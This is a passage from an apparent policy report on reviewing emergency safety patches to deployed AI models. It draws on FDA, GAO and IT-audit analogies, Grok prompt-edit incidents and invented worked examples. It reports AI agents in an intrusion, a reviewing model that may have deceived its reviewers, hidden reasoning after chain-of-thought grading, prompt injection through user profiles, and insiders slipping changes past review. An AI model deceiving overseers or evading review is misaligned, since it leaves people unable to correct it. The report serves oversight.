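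- Revert it if it doesn't stop the fault, or if it does more harm than the fault did. Staff must turn on containment first if attackers can still exploit the fault.

If the results are unclear, the reviewers shouldn't make the patch permanent, though they may be tempted to, particularly if nothing has gone wrong since the release. Many IT departments treat a quiet period as success. At VCU Technology Services, the change manager closes successful changes and arranges reviews of failed ones. Under the University of Adelaide's *Post Implementation Review Procedures*, the board looks over the previous week's successful changes each Wednesday, but holds a full review only if a board member or manager asks for one.

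User reports can miss problems with a patched AI model. A user who gets worse advice may never know that the old version would have answered differently, and attackers who find a way around the patch have no reason to report it. Relying on reports is reasonable for a printer driver, because users will complain if they can't print.

Four weeks without a visible incident is weak evidence that an emergency patch is sound. Suppose 15 of every 100 emergency patches are bad, and 6 of those 15 cause a visible incident within four weeks. Of the 94 patches that don't, 9 are bad, so four weeks without an incident lowers the chance that a patch is bad from 15% to just under 10%. The share of bad patches that cause a visible incident that soon may be lower than 6 in 15. In Li and Paxson's study of software security fixes, half of the fixes that broke something took more than 33 days to get a follow-up,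 and incomplete fixes usually took far longer.

OpenAI released models with a fault of this kind. As at Anthropic, the models that scored some of its training runs could see the trained model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI found the mistake by building an automatic detector and scanning past training runs with it. OpenAI might never have found the mistake if it had waited for an incident.

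### Why promised checks slip

Under its accelerated approval programme, the FDA lets some drugs for serious diseases go on sale before their makers have shown that patients benefit. The early evidence is usually an indirect measure, such as whether a tumour shrinks. The maker must then run a confirmatory trial. As with an emergency patch, people use the product before the main test is complete.

Many of those trials run late. In the 2022 report *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the inspector general of the US health department looked at all 278 drug applications approved this way between 1992 and 2021. Of the 104 with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 (34%) had at least one trial past its planned completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes,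 had spent more than $18 billion over four years on the drugs with late trials.

The 34% needs careful interpretation because applications leave the group when their trials finish, while those with late trials still under way stay in it. The same 35 applications were about 13% of all those the FDA had approved by this route, but that figure leaves out trials that finished late. A separate study reported by HCPLive found that 27 of 54 late trials had finished by September 2021, a median of one year after their deadlines. Another 24 were still incomplete, a median of 1.8 years overdue.

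*Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* found that 7 of 52 required studies had not started by January 2024, a median of 13.3 months after the drugs were approved.

An AI developer should be able to finish its checks more easily than a drug company can finish its trials, which take years and need willing patients. But the developer has some of the same reasons to delay. The patch is already in use, the tests cost money, and a bad result would mean more work.

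### Starting the review before release

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be "underway prior to approval, or within a specified time period" afterwards. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give some support for the idea in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. Among 102 uses of cancer drugs that had moved from accelerated to full approval, the median time to full approval was 2.78 years if the trial was already running when the FDA granted accelerated approval, and 5.59 years if it wasn't.

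An early start may not explain the whole difference, since a company with a promising drug may be more eager to begin its trial. The study also left out 34 approvals that were still waiting for a final outcome, so the true delays are probably longer.

Tibau and colleagues also found that drugs with little measured benefit at the time of accelerated approval took a median of 3.81 years, compared with 2.37 for the rest. Drugs with the most serious safety warning on their labels also took longer. The researchers advise doctors and patients to treat a delayed trial as a reason for caution. A developer should treat a late review of a patch the same way, because people may be putting it off for fear of the result.

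The FDA explained how it would use the new power in a draft, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). According to OncLive (2025), it would generally want a realistic completion date for the confirmatory trial, enough progress and planning to make that date believable, and the first patients enrolled. Richard Pazdur, then a senior FDA official, was blunter in an interview in Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval*, saying the FDA would not approve even a drug with demonstrated safety and efficacy if its trial wasn't under way.

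A developer could set similar conditions for granting break-glass access. The approval record would have to name a lead reviewer and give a decision date. It would also have to show that staff and computing time are set aside for the tests, and that the first test is already running on the exact files to be released. Most of this takes minutes if the scripts already exist. If an attack is doing severe damage, the developer can start the tests and the release at the same time.

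Some early tests will go to waste because engineers may change the patch again before release, but losing the first week while managers look for a reviewer would be much worse.

### Deadlines for each type of fix

Reviewers can finish some checks almost at once, without long tests. WashU IT requires every part of the department represented on its emergency board to review and approve an emergency change within 24 hours. An AI developer could use a similar deadline for checking the signatures, the files and the claimed urgency. The final decision has to wait for full re-evaluation, which takes about three weeks in the running example.

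The following deadlines are proposals, and each runs from the release of the fix.

| Fix | First check | Final decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Next working day | Weekly until staff lift it | Customers lose the feature for as long as it lasts |
| Rollback | 2 days | 1 week | The old version has passed review, so testers can concentrate on lost fixes and on newer parts running with it |
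| New classifier | 3 days | 4 weeks | It only adds refusals, but measuring the wrongful ones takes real traffic |
| System prompt edit | 1 day | 3 weeks | It can change the answers in any conversation |
| Retrained weights | Before release | 3 weeks | It can change behaviour on any subject, and the damage is hard to predict |

Three weeks leaves no spare time, so the tests must start on the day of release. The deadline for retrained weights applies to the rare case where the developer has no other fix.

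If a deadline passes, the system should automatically switch to the containment named in the approval record. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI adopted a similar default for its own testing after the Hugging Face incident. The company will alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves it.

The FDA's rules put less pressure on the company. FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence* (2025) explains that, under the 2022 reform, the agency can set milestones and target dates for a trial and can withdraw the drug's approval if the maker doesn't pursue the trial with due diligence. But the drug stays on sale until the agency acts. The reform also requires progress reports every six months, according to RAPS. For a patch, managers could use a short weekly report to see that a review was falling behind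 while they could still add staff.

### Who should do the review

The engineers who built the patch can explain it, but they shouldn't judge it, and neither should the people who approved it. Both groups would be marking their own work. The lead reviewer needs four kinds of access:

- the logs of the release, in a form that the patch team can't edit;
- the last fully reviewed version, ready to run beside the patched one;
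- the staff who made and approved the change;
- the board or an outside body, without needing a manager's permission.

The last of these protects a reviewer who finds that a senior manager overruled a refusal or exaggerated the urgency. For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) promised to take its findings to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It also added dated updates to its first public account, so readers could see what had changed. Reviewers should correct their own records the same way.

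OpenAI also brought in three outsiders, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms unusually openly in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They read records of about 1,300 agent runs, including the agents' reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

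The original plan gave the reviewers two days and a selection of about 285 records. The reviewers pointed out gaps in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set. To test whether this set was complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the run each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their records had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Without the later visits, their published report would have been based on records OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion.

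The team still worked under serious limits. They couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Locking away a dangerous model makes sense, but the developer should keep a secure way for reviewers to test it. The team also couldn't collect data directly from OpenAI's systems. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. They warn that it made mistakes and that they can't rule out that it deliberately deceived them. Patch reviewers should use a different model from the one under review if they can.

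OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty. The reviewers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their choices in writing the report.

The limited scope would be the biggest problem in reviewing a patch. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. The review didn't cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own report the same day. The outside team hadn't seen that report and didn't check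 its claims. A review with the same scope could explain an incident very well without assessing whether to keep the fix.

Some readers thought the terms were too restrictive. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* asked for the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. That would be hard to arrange for every classifier patch, so a developer could use its own independent reviewers for ordinary cases and bring in outsiders for retrained weights, irreversible harm or any sign of an insider's involvement.

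Redwood's review of the OpenAI training mistake shows how much a review depends on what the developer shares. OpenAI had concluded that the mistake probably did not make the models much harder to monitor. The reviewer mostly agreed and wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. But the tests could have missed a rare effect, such as a model learning to leave out an occasional mention of a harmful goal.

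The first draft of OpenAI's analysis also lacked information the reviewer needed, and OpenAI added most of it after he asked. Even then, he wouldn't have found the evidence convincing if he had assumed that OpenAI was choosing what to report. So a reviewer of a patch needs the raw records as well as the team's summary, especially if someone on the team might be hiding something.

### One review from start to finish

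The following review covers the classifier from the running example. All the details are invented.

Brandt started the full re-evaluation on Saturday 5 September at 13:50, ten minutes before the release engineer, P. Walsh, got access to the live system. By Monday a colleague had rescored the original report at the same severity level, so the emergency was genuine. Both approvers had signed before the release.

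Brandt recomputed the files' fingerprints and found that a settings file had changed since approval. According to the log, Walsh had raised the classifier's time limit from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds at 14:40 on Saturday because slow requests were getting through unchecked. The change was sensible, but nobody had approved it. The approver and the safety reviewer examined it on Tuesday 8 September and signed a separate record. Brandt reran the classifier's tests with the new limit because the first results were for a system customers weren't using.

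Staff then read samples of real requests that the classifier had blocked. By Thursday 10 September they found that it often stopped customers trying to fix security flaws in their own software. Saturday's test had estimated that the classifier would wrongly block 2.3% of harmless coding requests, and the real figure was about 2.5%. The average was accurate, but it did not show that most of the harm fell on a small group of users.

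On Friday 11 September, engineers trained a replacement classifier on many more examples of legitimate repair work. They ran it silently on live traffic to measure how many requests it would have blocked. Its own full re-evaluation began on Monday 14 September. That day the safety reviewer, S. Iyer, allowed long unattended tasks to resume, because testers had found that the emergency classifier worked in long conversations too.

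The full re-evaluation of the emergency patch finished on Thursday 24 September. By the decision date, the reviewers had these results:

| Measure | Before the patch | Emergency patch | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New variants of the attack that got through, out of 1,500 | 1,120 (75%) | 9 (0.6%) | 12 (0.8%) |
| Wrongful refusals of security repair requests (8,000 a day) | 5% | 44% | 9% |
| Wrongful refusals of other harmless coding requests (192,000 a day) | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
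| Total wrongful refusals a day | 1,360 | 6,400 | 2,064 |
| Weapons and suicide tests | Passed | Passed | Still running |

On Monday 28 September the reviewers decided to replace the patch, because reverting it would have reopened a jailbreak that anyone could find online, and keeping it would have blocked more than 3,000 extra repair requests a day, many from the people best placed to fix the flaws attackers were looking for. The replacement let through three more variants than the emergency patch, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

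The replacement did not qualify for the emergency route because the existing patch was already stopping the attack, so customers could wait a few more days for a better one. But the existing patch would expire on Thursday 1 October, before the replacement's tests were due to finish. The head of safety granted the one extension that the record allowed, until 8 October, and explained in writing that the alternative was to block all searches for software flaws, including legitimate ones.

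The reviewers also worked out why the original tests had missed the jailbreak. The attacker had presented the search for flaws as routine maintenance, and the test set contained almost no attacks disguised that way. This also explained why the classifier, which was built in a hurry, flagged real maintenance so often. Brandt gave a named engineer until 30 October to add such attacks, along with genuine repair requests, to the tests for every future release.

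The replacement passed its remaining tests on Friday 2 October and went live through the normal release process the following Monday. Walsh then removed the emergency classifier, and Brandt sent the board's safety committee the finished report, which recorded the unapproved change to the time limit.

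## How emergency routes are abused and how to detect it

Brandt's review of the classifier found one unapproved change, a longer time limit that Walsh had set for a good reason. The log recorded what changed and when, but not why, so it would have looked much the same if Walsh had been trying to weaken the classifier. Motives are easier to judge from a pattern of changes, so a developer also needs to watch how staff use the emergency route over months.

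### Why people misuse the route

| Misuse | Usual motive | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work labelled urgent | Saving weeks in a queue | A second person scores the fault much lower |
| An avoidable emergency | None, because the team simply planned badly | Staff knew about the deadline or weakness long before |
| Unrelated changes added to an urgent one | Avoiding a second approval | Part of the patch has nothing to do with the stated fault |
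| A temporary change that becomes permanent | The patch seems to work, and nobody wants to review it | Repeated extensions, or no expiry date |
| Approval after release as a formality | Finishing the paperwork | Late signatures, and reviews that never change anything |
| A harmful change by an insider | Getting an unreviewed change into the model | Possibly any of these signs |

Most people who misuse the emergency route probably mean well. An engineer with a small improvement and a three-week wait for review may think the rules were written for riskier work.

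Avoidable emergencies need different treatment because the danger is real by the time anyone asks for approval. For example, a team may know for a month that a patch expires on 1 October but start work on its replacement on 29 September. Refusing the replacement would expose customers to the danger because the team planned poorly. The approver should approve the replacement if it passes the tests, and record that the emergency was avoidable.

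An insider who wants a harmful change in production can exaggerate a minor fault or take advantage of a real emergency, when colleagues are tired and glad to get any fix. Requiring separate approvers and limiting what a patch may change make both harder. An inflated severity score looks the same whether the engineer was impatient or malicious, so one such error proves little. Investigators from outside the team should examine cases where several errors all weaken the same safeguard.

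When well-meaning engineers misuse the emergency route, they also make a malicious insider's patch harder to find. If a developer makes 4 emergency changes a quarter, an auditor can examine each one closely. If it makes 40 and the auditor still has time for only 4, a random sample has a 90% chance of missing a harmful patch. So even a developer that worries mainly about malicious insiders has to stop impatient engineers from misusing the route.

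### What auditors found in government IT departments

No AI developer appears to publish figures on how its staff use emergency routes. Auditors of American public bodies have examined emergency changes to ordinary IT systems, and several found approval procedures that hardly worked.

The Las Vegas City Auditor's Office's *Audit of Department of Information Technologies Change Control Procedures* (2021) examined 138 change requests from the first three months of 2020. The city's change board had approved 137 of them, none with any record of testing in the city's system, although the rules required a test of every change before release. Staff may have tested some changes without recording it, but the board approved them without seeing any results. In 2019, the board considered 540 requests and rejected two.

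The city's emergency rule was reasonable on paper. Board members could approve a change by email with a majority of those available, as long as more than half the board took part, and the board had to discuss the change at its next meeting. But nobody kept a list of members, and the auditors could identify only one member. The department was breaking its own voting rules both in meetings and when it approved emergency changes by email.

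The Metropolitan Council, a regional government body in Minnesota, had a board of about 50 members, with no record of who attended and no formal written approvals, according to its *Technology Change Management*. Its auditors couldn't fully test the controls because staff hadn't documented the changes.

Auditors who start from a list of recorded changes won't see those that bypassed the process, which can be the worst cases. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Information Technology Change Management Controls* (2018) found that the changes tested at the state's IT agency had followed the rules, but that most of the agency's systems had no way to detect a change that had bypassed the process. In 2015 an unauthorised change by a service provider had taken the state's email offline for 23 hours. The auditors recommended software that regularly compares each system with a known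 baseline. The agency agreed, but said it hadn't received the money it had requested for such tools in 2016 and 2017.

An AI developer can make this comparison with little effort if it already keeps fingerprints of its approved files. Each hour, a program can recompute the fingerprint of every live prompt, classifier and settings file and report any that don't match an approved file's fingerprint. The engineers who can change the live files shouldn't be able to change the program or its results.

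The baseline needs protection, because once an unapproved change becomes part of it, later comparisons will not flag that change. The US State Department's inspector general recommended a final check on each change before staff add it to the baseline, and lists the recommendation as implemented. Florida still had a related problem in February 2026. The Florida Auditor General's *Florida Accounting Information Resource Subsystem (FLAIR) and Selected Information Technology General Controls* (2026) calls for better controls to keep program changes in the state's accounting system from bypassing the normal process.

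The Las Vegas, Minnesota and Metropolitan Council auditors didn't report what share of changes were emergencies, or how many emergency changes were never approved afterward. The best guide to the share of emergencies is still the 3–5% that the FCA found at British financial firms.

### Federal rules issued without prior comment

Better counts exist for US federal regulations, which have their own emergency route. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and answers them in the final version. It may skip the proposal if it has "good cause" to find that this process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, pointed out in 1998 that the law's history and court decisions suggest a narrow reading of this exception (GAO's *Federal Rulemaking*).

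Agencies have often used the good cause exception. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that from 2003 to 2010, agencies skipped the proposal for about 35% of major rules, typically those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year, and about 44% of other rules. Of the rules issued without a proposal, agencies claimed good cause for 77% of the major ones and 61% of the others.

GAO examined 123 of the major rules more closely. Agencies had claimed good cause for 92 of them, but described an emergency in only 19. They cited a legal deadline for 36 and a law that dictated the rule's content for 31, sometimes giving more than one reason. GAO didn't judge whether the claims were justified, so these figures measure how often agencies used the exception rather than how often they abused it. When an agency cited a deadline, for example, Congress may have left it too little time, or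 the agency may have started late.

An AI developer can avoid some of this ambiguity by making staff choose a specific reason for each emergency, such as "attack under way" or "earlier patch about to expire". A reviewer can check whether a specific reason is true, but staff could call almost any patch urgent.

Agencies invited comments after publication on 77 of the 123 rules. By the end of June 2012, they had issued no follow-up to 26 of these. At least 15 of the 26 had drawn comments, including a health insurance rule that received 4,627. Agencies followed up on the other 51 and changed 31 of them, mostly in response to comments. In one case, the Department of Homeland Security dropped two requirements for screening air cargo, which made the rule cheaper to follow.

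The agencies may have followed up mainly on rules they already knew were flawed. But even if none of the 26 neglected rules needed changing, the agencies still changed 40% of all 77. If AI patches are similar, a developer that lets its reviews lapse will leave many faults in place, as the FDA's late drug trials also suggest. GAO asked the White House budget office to encourage agencies to respond to comments. The office saw little benefit in new guidance, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

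GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers 116 major interim rules, which take effect before the public can comment, from January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies claimed good cause for 71% of the 116 and issued no final version of 64 (55%). Some of those 64 probably didn't need one, since 30 of the 116 dealt with a temporary pandemic loan programme.

Before the pandemic, agencies issued between three and ten major rules a year through the fast procedures that GAO studied. The number was 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, then returned to about its old level. Agencies published estimates of economic effects for only 33% of the pandemic rules, against 93% of interim rules both before and after the public health emergency. If people reserve a fast route for real emergencies, its use should rise and fall with them, as it did here. If an AI developer's emergency changes stay at a high level for months after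 an attack has ended, staff have probably got used to the convenience.

Leaders can also widen an exception without rewriting it. In April 2025 a presidential memorandum told agencies to repeal certain regulations without prior public comment where the good-cause exception allowed it. GAO says it is too early to know the effect. The head of an AI company could similarly encourage every team to use the emergency route before a product launch. No single team would stand out, so the board also needs to see the company's total use of the route.

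American agencies have to publish their reasons for claiming good cause, and federal courts have examined such claims in dozens of cases, according to the Congressional Research Service. An AI developer's claim of an emergency normally stays inside the company, so nobody independent will question it unless an outside auditor or a board committee reads it.

### The Grok prompt edits

The two best-known unreviewed edits to a deployed model were made in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot of SpaceXAI, then called xAI. Neither is known to have used an emergency route, but they show what one unreviewed edit to a system prompt can do.

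In February 2025, xAI's Grok briefly stopped using sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who runs xAI, of spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the prompt without approval. xAI added that the employee used to work at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

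At about 3:15am Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt again. When users of the social network X asked about a baseball player or a picture of a dog, Grok began telling them about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim. xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that the edit had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" and that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

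The next day Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The edited prompt reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general, and The Decoder suggested that the Holocaust answer may have been a side effect. xAI didn't confirm this. If so, an edit about one political topic also changed Grok's answers on another. Broad testing of prompt edits is meant to catch this kind of damage.

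xAI reversed the edit and said it had investigated thoroughly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). But it didn't name the person responsible or explain how the edit got past the review. Outsiders have only xAI's word that these were unauthorised acts and not decisions by someone senior.

The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

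xAI did publish the prompts within days. That lets outsiders see changes, provided that the published text is the one in use, but it doesn't reveal other ways of steering a model. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. When someone asked for openness about those other methods too, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

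The monitoring didn't prevent more public failures. Two months after the May edit, Grok likened itself to Hitler. In August 2026, users got it to repeat a call for Musk's assassination by putting the words in their profiles, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* describes. Neither failure shows that an employee bypassed prompt review again. No outside audit of the extra checks appears to exist, so we can't tell whether xAI kept that promise.

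For most of 2025, the team responsible for preventing severe harms at xAI had only two or three people, according to a *Washington Post* investigation that enikos.gr's *Grok* relays. That team may not have been involved in reviewing prompts, but a company with so few safety staff will struggle to find independent reviewers. A former employee also told The Verge that safety was a dead area at the company, as Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch* reports.

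In June 2026 a former xAI engineer alleged that the company had fired him after he raised concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). The allegation doesn't concern the prompt edits. But colleagues are often the first to notice that an emergency looks invented, so a developer should let staff report this directly to the board or an outside auditor, and protect them from dismissal for doing so.

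### Warning signs that a developer can count

Five measures would catch most habitual misuse. The thresholds are suggestions, and each developer should adjust them after collecting a year of its own data.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Look closer if |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency share | Emergency changes divided by all changes | It passes 5% or doubles in a quarter |
| Repeat use | Emergency changes per team and per requester | One team's share is more than twice the company's |
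| Overdue reviews | Reviews past their deadline divided by reviews due | It passes 10% |
| Later reverted | Changes reverted divided by reviews completed | It passes 20%, or stays at zero |
| Unrecorded changes | Live files that match no approved version | There are any |

KnowledgeLeader, a website for auditors, also sets the limit for unauthorised changes at zero. The other measures need more judgement. For example, the percentage of changes that are emergencies falls if staff split ordinary changes into smaller ones, because this raises the total but not the number of emergencies. So the developer should report that number next to the percentage.

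A low share of reverted changes can be a bad sign too. If 15% of emergency patches were bad and reviewers caught them all, 20 reviews in a row would find nothing wrong only about 4% of the time. A developer whose last 20 reviews found nothing wrong should check whether its reviewers are running the tests or just signing the form.

### A quarter's figures

An invented developer collects these figures for one quarter. It waits until all the reviews are due before its board committee sees them.

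| Team | All changes | Emergency changes | Emergency share | Reviews overdue | Reviews completed | Reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 90 | 9 | 10% | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| System prompt | 60 | 9 | 15% | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Routing | 200 | 4 | 2% | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Access | 50 | 2 | 4% | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 24 | 6% | 5 | 19 | 4 |

The company's 6% is only just above the threshold, but the figure varies widely between teams. The classifier and prompt teams each made nine emergency changes. The classifier team responds to jailbreaks, so it should use the emergency route more than most teams. All nine of its changes followed reports from outside the company, and a second scorer agreed that eight were urgent.

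The prompt team made nine emergency changes, up from three in the previous quarter, and four of the nine were overdue for review. Of the five that had been reviewed, three were reverted, or 60%. The figure for the other teams together was one out of 14, or 7%. Dividing the prompt team's three reverted changes by all nine would give only 33%, which understates the problem because reviewers can't revert a change they haven't reviewed.

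With numbers this small, luck could be part of the explanation. If the four reverted changes had fallen at random among the 19 completed reviews, the prompt team would have had three or more of them about 4% of the time. With four teams to compare, one is also fairly likely to look unusual in some way. The figures are a good reason to investigate but don't prove wrongdoing.

Auditors then read the records of the prompt team's nine changes. Four were wording improvements that a product manager wanted before a launch. Two replaced temporary edits that were about to expire, as the team had known for weeks. The other three were real emergencies.

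One of those three contained an extra line that loosened the model's answers on an unrelated subject. Both approvers had signed the file without asking about the line, so the file's fingerprint matched the approved version. Investigators from outside the team found the same line in an old experimental prompt that the author had copied, so it was most likely a mistake. They still removed the line, retested the prompt and examined the author's other changes from the past year.

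The main cause of the abuse was that ordinary prompt edits waited three weeks for review, even when they changed only a few words. Disciplining the whole team would not have addressed this. The developer created a faster ordinary review for small edits, with a fixed set of broad tests, and made the team's manager responsible for patches about to expire. It also told approvers to reject any file with a line that the stated fault didn't explain.

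### Quotas and audits

A monthly limit on emergency changes would sometimes block patches for genuine emergencies. Suppose a developer has three genuine emergencies a month on average, arriving at random, and allows no more than five emergency changes a month. By the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of independent events in a period, about 8% of months would bring six or more emergencies, so the limit would block a needed patch in roughly one month a year.

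In practice it would be worse, because emergencies aren't independent. One published jailbreak can inspire a dozen variants in a week. A limit of ten fast rules a year would have been enough for American agencies in every year from 2013 to 2019, but in 2020 they issued 45. A fixed quota is most likely to run out when people most need the route.

Quotas on emergency changes also affect how teams behave before they reach the limit. A team with one emergency change left may hold it back while attackers use a jailbreak, or combine two fixes in one release to use only one approval. Someone may also make the change without recording it.

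A softer limit avoids most of these problems. A team that exceeds it can still release, without delay, any patch that meets the normal conditions for an emergency. But an auditor from outside the team rescores all its recent emergencies within, say, two working days, and the team can't release new features until it has finished its overdue reviews. This slows ordinary product work rather than leaving customers exposed to an attack. Switching off a feature or restricting access shouldn't count towards the limit, so that teams don't hesitate to contain a failure in order to stay under it.

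The developer should also track how long it takes to stop a confirmed attack. If that time grows after the limit takes effect, staff are probably avoiding the emergency route when they need it, and the developer should raise the limit.

Statistics on emergency patches won't reveal an insider who makes a single harmful change. One bad patch a year barely changes any of the percentages, and a careful insider will get the review done on time. Only someone who reads the patch and tests what it does has a good chance of finding the harm. At 24 emergency changes a quarter and a day's work on each, one auditor could examine them all in about five weeks. If the developer can't spare that much time, the auditor should read every emergency change that touches a safeguard and a random sample of the others, without telling the teams which ones.
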